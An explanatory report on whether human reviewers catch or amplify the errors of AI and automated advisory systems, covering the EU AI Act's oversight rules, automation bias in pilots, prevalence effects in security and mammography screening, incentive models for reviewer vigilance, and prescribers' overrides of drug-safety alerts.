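# Whether people catch or amplify the errors of AI advisory systems

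## What it means to catch or amplify an AI error

Many AI systems give advice, such as a recommendation, risk score, alert or draft, that a person can accept, change or set aside. In this report, the adviser is the system and the reviewer is the person who decides. Some hospitals, courts, police forces and software firms use this arrangement, and they often count on the reviewer to stop the adviser's mistakes.

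A spelling and grammar checker is a familiar example. The software underlines a phrase and suggests a replacement, which the writer can accept or reject. The software is usually right, but it sometimes flags a correct sentence, and a writer who trusts it then introduces an error. It also misses real mistakes, such as "the manager excepted the offer", and a writer who sees no underline may stop looking for them. In both cases the writer probably knew enough to avoid the error. A study would therefore need to measure both how many of the software's mistakes writers correct and whether writers who use it make mistakes they would have avoided without it.

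### The reviewer as a legal safeguard

The EU AI Act will soon require human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include certain uses in employment, education and law enforcement. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires the provider of such a system to supply it in a form that lets the people overseeing it understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of a possible tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much, which the Article calls automation bias. Researchers use this term from psychology for letting automated advice replace one's own search for and weighing of evidence. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must also separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can lift this requirement for police,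 migration, border and asylum work.

None of this applies yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the main start date from 2 August 2026, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

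*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) notes that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names, and that the duty to make people aware of it falls on the provider, which has limited control over its causes. The provider designs the screen and writes the instructions, while the organisation that uses the system sets the workload, training and working conditions, all of which affect how closely people check. That organisation must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but the clause requiring this does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier also expect enforcement to be difficult, because one bad decision rarely proves automation bias.

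*AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes human review as the safeguard that is quickly becoming the default in American policy, from the White House's national AI framework to state legislation. *Overreliance on AI* (Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2022), a literature review for Microsoft, observes that calls for oversight make users "the last line of defense against AI failures."

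The best-known objection comes from Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Green surveyed 41 such policies and found that they assume people can tell when an algorithm is wrong and correct it, which the evidence suggests people mostly cannot do. If Green is right, promising a human check also does harm by making it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty tool, and for both vendor and agency to blame whoever signed off. Green quotes makers and users of risk scores for courts and child-protection agencies offering human oversight as reassurance. Green proposes requiring agencies to show evidence that the oversight works before they adopt a tool.

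Green's claim is empirical, and it could be true of bail decisions but not of chest X-rays. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, are less pessimistic about oversight itself, though they too warn that overseers can miss errors and introduce new ones. To settle the question for any one setting, researchers need a way to count both the missed errors and the new ones.

### Four outcomes

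An AI system's advice can be right or wrong, and the reviewer can accept or override it. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) bases its analysis on the four resulting combinations.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser is right | Right decision | Wrong decision (underreliance) |
| Adviser is wrong | Wrong decision (overreliance) | Right decision, if only two options exist (a catch) |

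Two rates summarise the table. The catch rate is the share of the adviser's wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects. The wrongful override rate is the share of the adviser's right outputs that the reviewer replaces with a wrong decision. Most of what follows depends on the two rates having different denominators.

Overreliance takes two forms. In an error of commission, the reviewer follows wrong advice, like the writer who "corrects" a good sentence. In an error of omission, the reviewer misses something because the adviser did not flag it. The table covers omissions too, if silence counts as advice that nothing is wrong. A wrong flag shows the reviewer where to look, but the reviewer can catch a missing flag only by searching the whole document, scan or baggage image as if the adviser were not there. A reviewer may be good at catching one kind of error and poor at catching the other, so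 a single catch rate for both can mislead.

Measuring how often people catch or amplify AI errors requires knowing which outputs were wrong, and in daily work people often learn that late or never. Researchers therefore plant errors to see who notices. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, who work for an institute developing a commercial test of AI skills, used this method in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026). They had to insert the errors with code after the model had written its draft, because the model refused an instruction to state a falsehood. They also included true but surprising statements, because a candidate who distrusted everything would get top marks on a test that counted only catches.

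### When a check removes more errors than it adds

Let e be the adviser's error rate, c the catch rate and w the wrongful override rate, in a task with two options, so that rejecting a wrong answer always produces the right one. Errors reach the final decision by two routes. The adviser errs in a share e of cases and the reviewer lets a share 1 − c of those through. The adviser is right in the other 1 − e, and the reviewer spoils a share w of those. The final error rate is therefore

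e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w.

With no reviewer it would be e. The check helps only if the sum is smaller than e, which means that the errors caught, ec, must outnumber the right answers spoiled, (1 − e)w. Dividing both by ew gives the condition

c/w > (1 − e)/e.

The right-hand side is the number of correct outputs for every wrong one. If a reviewer of 1,000 cases catches 40% of the wrong outputs and wrongly overrides 5% of the correct ones, c/w is 8.

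| Adviser's error rate | Errors before review | Caught | Right answers spoiled | Errors after review | c/w must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 80 | 40 | 160 | 4 |
| 10% | 100 | 40 | 45 | 105 | 9 |
| 2% | 20 | 8 | 49 | 61 | 49 |

The same person, checking with the same skill, reduces a poor adviser's errors by a fifth but triples a good adviser's. Their checking makes no net difference when the adviser is wrong one time in nine. With an adviser that is wrong 2% of the time, even a reviewer who caught every error would add more errors than they removed if they wrongly overrode more than about 2% of the right answers. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which compared ways of combining human and AI judgements on ten real datasets, found that right AI choices were far more common than wrong ones. It therefore traces much of its best method's advantage to confirming the right ones.

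The example holds c and w fixed while the adviser improves, but in practice they are unlikely to stay fixed. Schoeffer and colleagues cite experiments in which people came to rely too much on good automation and too little on bad. A reviewer who rarely sees an error will probably override less often, which preserves more right answers but lets through a larger share of the remaining errors. At the extreme, the reviewer accepts everything, c and w both fall to zero, and the final error rate equals the adviser's.

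Peh and colleagues analyse checking using signal detection theory, which distinguishes between how well a reviewer can tell wrong outputs from right ones (sensitivity) and how much evidence the reviewer wants before stepping in (the criterion). Telling people to be more sceptical lowers the criterion, which increases both catches and wrongful overrides. Only better information, more skill or more time raises sensitivity.

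This distinction changes how to interpret the table. On the theory's standard assumptions, a reviewer as sensitive as the one in the example could choose to step in less often, wrongly overriding about 1% of right answers and catching about 19% of wrong ones. At an adviser error rate of 10%, that would reduce 100 errors to about 91 instead of raising them to 105, with no gain in skill. At 2%, even the best criterion would prevent only about one error in 8,000 cases, so a reviewer of that skill might as well accept everything.

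### When one mistake costs more than the other

So far every mistake has counted the same. Suppose instead that a wrong output which slips through costs M, and a right output which the reviewer spoils costs S. The check pays when ecM is greater than (1 − e)wS, or

c/w > (1 − e)/e × S/M.

In the 2% case, the reviewer catches 8 errors and wrongly overrides 49 right answers, so the check is worth having if a missed error does more than about six times as much harm as a wrongful override. Suppose the cases are scans, all 20 of the adviser's errors are missed tumours, and a missed tumour does ten times as much harm as a needless follow-up. If all 49 wrongful overrides lead to needless follow-ups, the check prevents 80 units of harm and causes 49, so it reduces total harm even though it triples the number of errors.

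However, a missed tumour is equally harmful whether the adviser or the reviewer causes it, so a reviewer who dismisses correct warnings can do more harm than good. Suppose that 100 of the adviser's 980 correct outputs were tumour warnings, and that the reviewer wrongly overrides 5% of the warnings and 5% of the other correct outputs. Of these 49 overrides, 5 dismiss a real tumour, at a loss of ten units each, and 44 cause needless follow-ups, at one unit each. The total loss of 94 exceeds the gain of 80, so the check does net harm. "Better safe than sorry" therefore justifies a reviewer who only adds warnings, but not one who also dismisses them.

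Legal incentives also affect this ratio. Laux and Ruschemeier think Article 14 may encourage providers to nudge reviewers towards overcorrection, since the law mentions the bias towards accepting advice but not the bias towards rejecting it. They allow that a legislature might choose this knowingly, accepting some human error to keep decisions in human hands. People whose valid claims were wrongly rejected by a reviewer would still be harmed.

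Reviewers' time also costs money. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), which concerns software that reads financial documents, shows that review lowers the expected loss only if the reduction in the error rate, multiplied by the cost of an error, is greater than the cost of the review. In the 20% row of the table, review reduces the error rate to 16%, so if an error costs €500, a review that costs more than €20 is not worth doing. In the other two rows, review would not lower the expected loss even if it were free, as long as all errors cost the same.

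### Why override rates mislead

Organisations that want to show that their reviewers are checking AI advice often count overrides, because the number is easy to get from logs. The override rate is the share of all advice that reviewers reject, rightly or wrongly. Schoeffer and colleagues show that it reveals little about accuracy. Suppose an adviser is right in seven cases out of ten and a reviewer overrides three of the ten. The override rate is 30% whichever three the reviewer picks, but the final decisions are 100% accurate if all three overrides fall on wrong outputs, 80% if two do, 60% if one does, and 40% if none do. A reviewer who picked three at random would average 58%, below the 70% that the adviser achieves alone.

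Such a log would show the reviewer in the worked example overriding often, 85 times per 1,000 cases at the 10% error rate, but more than half of those overrides would be mistakes. Low rates are just as hard to interpret. Hospital prescribers who dismiss most drug-safety alerts may be ignoring good warnings or correctly dismissing bad ones. They may also have alert fatigue, a decline in attention after many irrelevant or repeated alerts, and so dismiss both good and bad warnings.

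A reviewer who overrides an adviser more than twice as often as it errs must be adding more errors than they catch, because they cannot catch more errors than the adviser makes. If the adviser errs in 2% of cases, for example, this happens once the reviewer overrides more than 4% of its advice. In a small trial, however, a reviewer can beat the adviser by luck. In the ten-case example, a reviewer who chose three overrides at random would do so about 18% of the time.

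### Two comparisons

Testing whether the person's check works requires a different comparison from testing whether the adviser helps. Comparing the reviewer and adviser together against the adviser alone shows what the person adds. To measure what the adviser adds, a study has to compare the pair against the unaided baseline, which is how well the same kind of person decides the same cases without the adviser.

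Comparing the pair with people alone can give the opposite result from comparing it with the adviser alone. Suppose that unaided people would make 150 errors in the 1,000 cases. With the adviser that errs in 10% of them, they make 105. That is 45 fewer errors than people make alone, which matters to a hospital deciding whether to buy the software. But it is five more than the adviser makes alone, which matters to a hospital deciding whether the software still needs a reviewer. With the adviser that errs in 20% of cases, the pair makes 160 errors, which is 40 fewer than the adviser alone but ten more than people alone. Complementarity means that the pair does better than both the person alone and the adviser alone. Across many experiments, according to Peh and colleagues, people with AI do better on average than people alone, but often do worse than whichever of the person or the AI is better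 alone.

Totals also may not show where the harm arises. In the last example, the adviser gets 800 cases right and 200 wrong. Unaided, people might make 70 errors among the 800 and 80 among the 200. With the adviser, they might make 40 and 120. Good advice then prevents 30 errors, and bad advice causes 40 in cases that people would have got right alone. Amplification means that people do worse on the cases the adviser gets wrong than they would have done without it.

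Amplification is a stronger claim than overreliance because it requires that people do worse with the AI's advice than without it. A reviewer who accepts 60% of wrong outputs is overrelying, but if the cases are so hard that unaided people would also miss 60% of them, the adviser has made nothing worse. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a set of difficult questions on which people adopted most of the AI's wrong suggestions but scored no worse than people without help.

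To tell whether a reviewer who missed an error was misled by the adviser or would have missed it anyway, researchers need an unaided judgement on the same cases. They can use a separate group that never sees the advice, or ask each reviewer for an answer before showing it. The second method is also a remedy, since recording a judgement first is a form of cognitive forcing, a procedure that makes people think before they see the advice. It also changes the behaviour under study, because people may cling to their first answer. Ordinary workplaces seldom collect unaided judgements, so researchers cannot make this distinction from workplace records alone.

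## Pilots and baggage screeners watching for rare failures

Research on automation bias began in aviation. By the 1990s airliners carried computers that worked out routes, monitored the engines and diagnosed faults. Psychologists wanted to know whether crews still checked their instruments when a computer was also doing so.

### An aid that was right 88 times in 100

In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published what Aviation Today (2000) described as the first direct comparison of people doing cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help. According to *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, eighty students each flew eight short trials on a simple simulator. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a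 marked point on a map.

Half the students had an aid that announced these events and named the button to press. Across 100 events, it failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

| Events handled correctly | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Aid right (88 events) | 83.0 | 71.9 |
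| Aid gave no prompt (6 events) | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid gave a wrong instruction (6 events) | 2.1 | Not reported |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

When the aid gave no prompt, students who had it missed 41% of the events, compared with 3% for students who had never had one. This is amplification, because both groups faced the same events and were scored the same way (any button press counted as noticing). When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65% of the time. Only one student followed none of the six wrong instructions, and 23% followed all six.

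The aided students still did better overall because the aid was usually right. They handled 88.7% of events correctly, but they would have handled 88% correctly by always following the aid without looking at a gauge. Their checking added so little because, although they caught 47% of the aid's errors, they mishandled nearly 6% of the events it got right, perhaps through slips while busy with the joystick.

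Overconfidence in the aid does not explain this. The aid was right about 94% of the time, both in announcing events and in its instructions, but students guessed about 82% for each. Skitka suggested to Aviation Today that people take the path of least mental effort and that they try less hard when they share a job, even with a computer. Either tendency could lead a student to stop scanning the gauges while believing that the aid missed one event in five. If so, warning people that an adviser makes mistakes will not be enough to make them check it.

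### Professional pilots

Professional pilots, not only students, followed a false warning on simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco. The researchers reminded the pilots of five other signs of an engine fire, then had the warning system announce a fire that did not exist. Virtually all of them shut down the engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. Aviation Today also mentions a separate study in which 75% of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots with paper checklists.

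Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making professional pilots accountable for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who said they already felt accountable for how they used the automation did double-check it more and make fewer errors, but this is only a correlation, and careful pilots may simply be the ones who report feeling accountable. In a 2000 follow-up by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students held accountable for their overall performance or accuracy showed less automation bias. Perhaps the experiment with pilots had no such effect because professional pilots already feel as accountable as an experimenter can make them.

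### When other work competes for attention

Having to operate a joystick at the same time probably contributed to the students' errors. In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people monitor an automated system that sometimes failed, either alongside other tasks or on its own. Among people with other tasks, those whose system had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures after about 20 minutes than those whose system's reliability varied. The researchers called this complacency. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and the pattern of reliability made no difference. Someone with several tasks has to neglect something, and is likely to neglect a system that has behaved the same way for 20 minutes.

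Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in 2010. According to Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, they saw complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of the same processes of attention and decision-making. Romeo and Conti also cite evidence that automation bias occurs in people doing a single task, so giving reviewers nothing else to do may not prevent it. The evidence they cite suggests that the bias depends more on mental load, and on how hard the advice is to verify, than on multitasking itself. A pilot can check a fire warning by looking at a few other instruments, whereas checking an AI's reading of a tissue sample means examining the tissue again.

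Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts, most with over 15 years' experience, to estimate what percentage of the cells in 20 tissue images were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test on a sample with too few tumour cells can miss a mutation. The experts judged every image alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on screen. A countdown gave them ten seconds for half the images. The AI was a working model, highly accurate on about half the images and substantially wrong on the rest.

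On average the AI helped. The experts' typical error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. In 67 of 560 consultations, an expert moved their estimate across 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test, to agree with the AI. The AI's advice corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and overturned a correct first judgement in the other 38 (7% of all consultations).

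This 7% is a share of all consultations, including the many in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone, so it does not show that overreliance was rare when the AI was wrong. If the AI had been on the wrong side of the line in four of the 20 images, for example, 112 consultations would have involved wrong advice, and 38 would be about a third of them. But some of the 38 may have had nothing to do with the AI, since experts who estimate the same image twice will sometimes land on different sides of a line. A group that judged the images twice without help would have shown how often this happens.

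Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, as there were 19 with the countdown and 19 without. They appeared more severe under the countdown, with an average error of 27.8 points against 19.4, but the errors varied so widely that with so few cases the difference could easily be chance, and Rosbach and colleagues did not test it statistically. Their evidence that hurried experts relied more on the AI is stronger. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it), average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under the countdown. The most experienced experts scored almost 0.2 lower than the least experienced, other things being equal. Poor advice still influenced people, though less than good advice did.

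### Why rare targets are missed

Rarity also makes people more likely to miss things, even with no adviser involved. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. WBUR (2011) reports an example from the vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe, based on laboratory experiments. If 20 of 40 X-rayed bags contain a gun or knife, a typical searcher misses about four of the weapons. If the same 20 bags are mixed into a pile of 1,000, the searcher misses eight or nine.

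Experts, too, are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports a study by Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe in which mammogram readers missed 30% of cancers in ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, but 12% of the same cancers in a test set where it was common. People are also more likely to miss a particular kind of target when that kind is rare. In a baggage-screening game covered in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A person reviewing an AI system's advice might similarly become good at catching its usual mistakes but still miss an unusual one.

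The review *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* partly explains why people miss more targets when targets are rare. As targets become rarer, people look at fewer objects, decide sooner that nothing is there, and raise fewer false alarms. In signal detection terms, much of the effect is a stricter criterion for reporting a target, which can be a sensible response to rarity unless a miss is far worse than a false alarm.

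None of these searchers was checking an AI's advice. If the effect also occurs in people who are, it is another reason to expect both the catch rate and the wrongful override rate to fall as an adviser improves.

Screeners may also miss more the longer they work without a break. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss aviation-security research centre, describes a study of working airport screeners in which detection began to fall after ten minutes when workload was high. The first drop was only 2%, but the decline then accelerated. The EU lets screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that researchers know little about how performance changes over a session.

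### Fake threats

Airports try to counter the prevalence effect by making threats appear more often. Threat image projection software inserts pictures of guns, knives or bombs into the X-ray images of real passengers' bags and records whether the screener reports them. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) described the software's arrival at American checkpoints, where officials hoped it would make screeners more diligent. Schwaninger and Wales trace the principle to the psychologist Donald Broadbent's 1964 discussion of radar operators and industrial inspectors.

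The system gives screeners more targets to find and tells them immediately whether they found each one. Real threats are too rare to provide this practice. Because the software records where it puts each fake, the airport can also calculate the share that screeners catch. But that rate only measures how well they find fakes, and they may do better on those than on real weapons if the images look artificial.

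Laboratory evidence gives qualified support to planting test cases. Wolfe's group tried seven ways of reducing the prevalence effect, including making people respond more slowly and having them search in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and it also increased false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case. A hospital that can afford a second reader may therefore gain nothing by using planted cases instead.

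### What vigilance costs

Employers could also try paying people to stay alert. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton business school argue that this becomes more expensive as AI improves, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Knowledge at Wharton, reviewers of a very reliable system must check outputs that are almost always correct, so the pay needed to keep them checking rises sharply. A firm might then rationally avoid the better AI, or adopt it and drop the human check even where it would be worthwhile.

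Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, set out the mathematics in a general form. Its logic shows up in a small example. Suppose that careful checking costs a reviewer €0.50 of effort per case and catches 80% of the adviser's errors, while careless checking costs nothing and catches none. The employer cannot see which the reviewer does, so it pays an amount R for each correct final decision. Let e be the adviser's error rate. Careful work raises the chance of a correct decision by 0.8e, so the reviewer will bother only if

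0.8eR ≥ €0.50, or R ≥ €0.625/e.

| Adviser's error rate | Pay needed per correct decision | Loss prevented per case, if a missed error costs €1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | €6.25 | €80 |
| 2% | €31.25 | €16 |
| 0.1% | €625 | €0.80 |

In every row, checking prevents more loss than the €0.50 of effort it takes. But at an error rate of 2%, the employer would have to pay about €31 to prevent €16 of loss, so it drops the check. Nearly all of that money would reward the reviewer for decisions the adviser got right anyway. Yin and colleagues prove that no payment rule based only on accuracy avoids this problem. With simple rules like this one, pay must rise at least in proportion to 1/e. With more elaborate rules, it still grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero, though possibly more slowly.

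One of the most important assumptions behind this result is that pay can never be negative. If the employer instead pays a flat €0.625 per case and fines the reviewer €31.25 for each missed error, again at an error rate of 2%, careful work is worth the effort. As errors become rarer, the fine must grow, but the employer's cost never exceeds €0.625 per case. Few employees would accept a €625 fine for one missed error, but professionals face something similar when a mistake could mean losing their licence or, for a pilot, their life. The paradox is therefore likely to affect hourly data checkers more than airline captains.

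The model also assumes that employers cannot observe effort. Software can record whether a reviewer opened the original document and for how long, although a reviewer can open a document without reading it. Finally, the model assumes that people check only for money. Knowledge at Wharton argues that professional norms alone will not sustain attention when AI rarely fails, but the pilots who felt accountable checked more, which suggests that norms have some effect.

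Other simplifications make vigilance look easier to achieve with incentives than it is. In the model, people who make an effort reliably catch errors, but the prevalence experiments suggest that rarity itself makes people stop searching sooner. Rewards only partly offset this effect. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that unequal rewards improved detection of rare targets, but that prevalence affected performance more than reward did. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) found that better-designed incentives improved the joint performance of people and AI, but also increased mental load, so people completed fewer tasks.

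Yin and colleagues propose a remedy similar to the airports' fake threats, but with a bonus. The employer plants errors in the AI's advice on a small share of cases whose answers it already knows, and pays the reviewer for each planted error they correct. In the example above, planting errors in 5% of cases and paying €12.50 per catch makes careful checking worthwhile and costs an average of €0.50 per case, whether the AI's own error rate is 10% or 0.1%. The reviewer must not be able to tell planted errors from real ones, so Yin and colleagues suggest reusing mistakes the AI has actually made. They tested the scheme on survey and protein data, but the workers were simulated and followed the model's assumptions.

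The model also leaves out wrongful overrides, in which a reviewer rejects a correct output. Real workers could reject everything to collect every bonus. An employer who pays for catches would therefore need to include correct outputs that look wrong, as Peh and colleagues did in their test, and deduct something for each one the reviewer rejects.

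## Hospital prescribers and drug-safety alerts

Hospital doctors see warnings about their prescriptions all day. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) reports 323 alerts for every 100 inpatient drug orders at two Saudi hospitals. Across inpatients and outpatients, prescribers overrode 95.2% of 4.4 million alerts.

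The adviser here is the alert software, which usually follows fixed rules rather than learning from data. The reviewer is whoever orders the drug, such as a doctor or nurse practitioner. An irrelevant alert counts as wrong advice, so a prescriber who overrides one has caught an error.

### How an order triggers an alert

When a prescriber enters an order on a computer, the software compares it with the patient's record, including current drugs, allergies, age and test results, and with a database of known dangers. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) describes how this worked at a Baltimore hospital. The hospital licensed a database that graded interactions between drugs from mild to contraindicated, and chose which grades would trigger an alert. When a prescriber tried to sign orders, a window opened and listed the warnings in identical type,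 sometimes more than a dozen for a single drug. The prescriber could click "Override" to place the order or "Erase Order" to cancel it, but had to click again to see exactly which drugs interacted.

Some alerts depend on a calculation. Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, studied software that warns about drugs that are risky for people with weak kidneys. It uses the Cockcroft-Gault equation to estimate how fast the kidneys clear creatinine, a waste product, from the blood. For a man, the equation is

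clearance in mL/min = (140 − age) × weight in kg / (72 × blood creatinine in mg/dL).

An 80-year-old man who weighs 60 kg and has a creatinine level of 1.0 has a clearance of 50. The software treats anything below 50 as kidney impairment. If his next blood test shows a creatinine level of 1.1, his clearance falls to about 45, and renewing his prescription for the diabetes drug metformin triggers an alert.

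Alerts also differ in how much they interrupt. A passive alert is a line of text that needs no response. A soft stop makes the prescriber cancel the order, change it or override the alert, often giving a reason. A hard stop blocks the order until the prescriber takes another step, usually phoning the pharmacy.

Prescribers seldom give informative reasons for overriding alerts. For 81% of overrides at the Saudi hospitals, they either chose "Physician Approved Override" from a menu or selected no reason. A few typed their own reasons, but 68% of those entries were nonsense such as "Gjgfh".

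### Why most alerts are false alarms

Suppose that 50 of every 10,000 orders are dangerous, and that a rule flags 90% of the dangerous orders and 10% of the harmless ones. It produces 45 correct alerts and 995 false alarms, so only 4.3% of its alerts are right. This share is the positive predictive value. If p is the share of orders that are dangerous, s the share of dangerous orders that the rule flags, and f the share of harmless orders that it flags, the positive predictive value is

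ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

Making the rule more sensitive barely raises the share of its alerts that are correct. Even if it flagged all 50 dangerous orders, only 4.8% of its alerts would be correct. For half of its alerts to be correct, it would have to flag fewer than 0.5% of harmless orders instead of 10%.

Real alerts can perform about this badly. In *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* (2022), only one in eleven interaction alerts justified action before the patient's next regular visit. The rest were irrelevant or concerned risks doctors were already managing.

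Limiting alerts to the most serious dangers does not necessarily stop prescribers from overriding them. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* (2022) covers 38,409 alerts that a teaching hospital's software classed as "very severe". Prescribers overrode 88.2% of them, and pharmacists who reviewed overrides made a recommendation in only 3.2% of cases. One combination of blood thinners accounted for half the alerts. The software ignored relevant facts about patients, such as heart readings, and looked for interactions over too long a period.

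### High override rates with opposite meanings

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies with average override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. In many of the studies, clinicians or pharmacists also read patients' records and judged whether each override was clinically justified. The share judged justified ranged from 29.4% to 100%, and from 0% to 95% for drug-interaction alerts. Some of this spread is probably because each research team wrote its own criteria for a justified override, but the alerts also differed.

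Two studies show how much the alerts matter. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) found that only 28 of 382 alerts (7.3%) from a Seoul emergency department were clinically relevant. Cho and colleagues examined kidney alerts from primary care practices affiliated with two Boston teaching hospitals.

| | Seoul, various alerts | Boston, kidney alerts |
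|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 92.9% of 382 | 78.2% of 4,120 |
| Appropriate overrides | 340 of 355 (95.8%) | 85 of 289 sampled (29.4%) |

The Seoul doctors overrode more alerts, but only about 4% of their overrides were mistaken, compared with 71% in the Boston sample. Park and colleagues had picked 20 types of alert that doctors often overrode, expecting them to be less relevant. The designers of the Boston system had already switched off warnings about mild kidney impairment and limited the list of drugs, so more of the remaining alerts deserved attention.

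Neither group was good at recognising the alerts that mattered. The Seoul doctors wrongly overrode 15 of the 28 relevant alerts (54%). If the Boston sample is typical, prescribers there rejected at least 72% of the alerts they should have followed. It may not be typical, because it covered only prescribers who had received more than 20 kidney alerts, and they overrode more than their colleagues did.

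The Seoul figures also give a rough estimate of what the alerts achieved. Obeying all 382 would have meant 354 unnecessary changes, and ignoring them all would have left 28 problems in place. The doctors made 23 mistakes, overriding 15 relevant alerts and following eight irrelevant ones, and the researchers could not classify another six responses. The doctors did far better than the software would have done alone, but the software prevented a net total of at most five mistakes. The researchers often disagreed at first about which responses were appropriate, so even that small gain is uncertain.

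Logs can also exaggerate how often prescribers follow alerts. The Seoul log recorded 182 of the 382 alerts as followed. At least 155 of those were really overrides, mostly because doctors reordered the same drug within 48 hours.

In Boston, prescribers usually justified an override by saying the patient had tolerated the drug before, but only 32% of those overrides were appropriate. A patient who has tolerated a drug for years can still be at risk once their kidneys weaken. Most of the appropriate overrides involved a temporary dip in kidney function or a reading close to the cut-off, like the 80-year-old's.

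A high overall rate of appropriate overrides can also hide the most dangerous mistakes. Alsaidan and colleagues found that 79.5% of 307 sampled overrides were appropriate, but among the 37 that concerned newly recorded drug allergies, only 16 (43.2%) were.

### Overrides and injuries

Five studies in Poly and colleagues' review examined adverse drug events (injuries caused by medication), and all five linked inappropriate overrides to more of them. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) cites research that found a sixfold increase in risk. The absolute numbers can be small. *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (AHRQ PSNet, 2017), a summary on a US government patient-safety site, describes a review of more than 47,000 overridden alerts in intensive care that identified seven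 adverse drug events. These events were more likely after mistaken overrides.

Such comparisons do not show how many injuries prescribers would have prevented by following the alerts. Experts judge an override inappropriate partly because the record shows that the patient was at risk, so we would expect more injuries among those patients. But if experts can identify the riskier overrides from the records, better software might be able to identify those cases before it interrupts anyone.

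### Volume, repetition and fatigue

Alert fatigue is the usual explanation for high override rates, but the term covers different mechanisms. Clinicians may receive too many alerts to sort the useful from the useless, or become desensitised to an alert they have seen many times. Hospitals should remove alerts if they have the first problem, and could change how alerts look if they have the second.

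Ancker, Edwards and colleagues tested both explanations in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017), using records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The records contained about 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts. Clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept reminders, but acceptance was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit. It was a further 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year.

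If the first of these relationships is causal, adding reminders can eventually reduce the number that clinicians follow. A clinician who receives three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them acts on an average of 0.6 per visit. With a fourth reminder, acceptance would fall to 14%, and the clinician would act on 0.56. The typical clinician in the study received 3.2 per visit. However, clinicians with more reminders may have had more complicated patients, and the researchers could only partly adjust for this.

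Repeated alerts can lower the acceptance rate without causing fatigue. When clinicians had overridden the first instance of a drug alert, they overrode later instances for the same patient 99.9% of the time. Many may have been repeating a decision they had already made. Ancker and colleagues did not judge whether overrides were appropriate, so they could not distinguish consistency from inattention.

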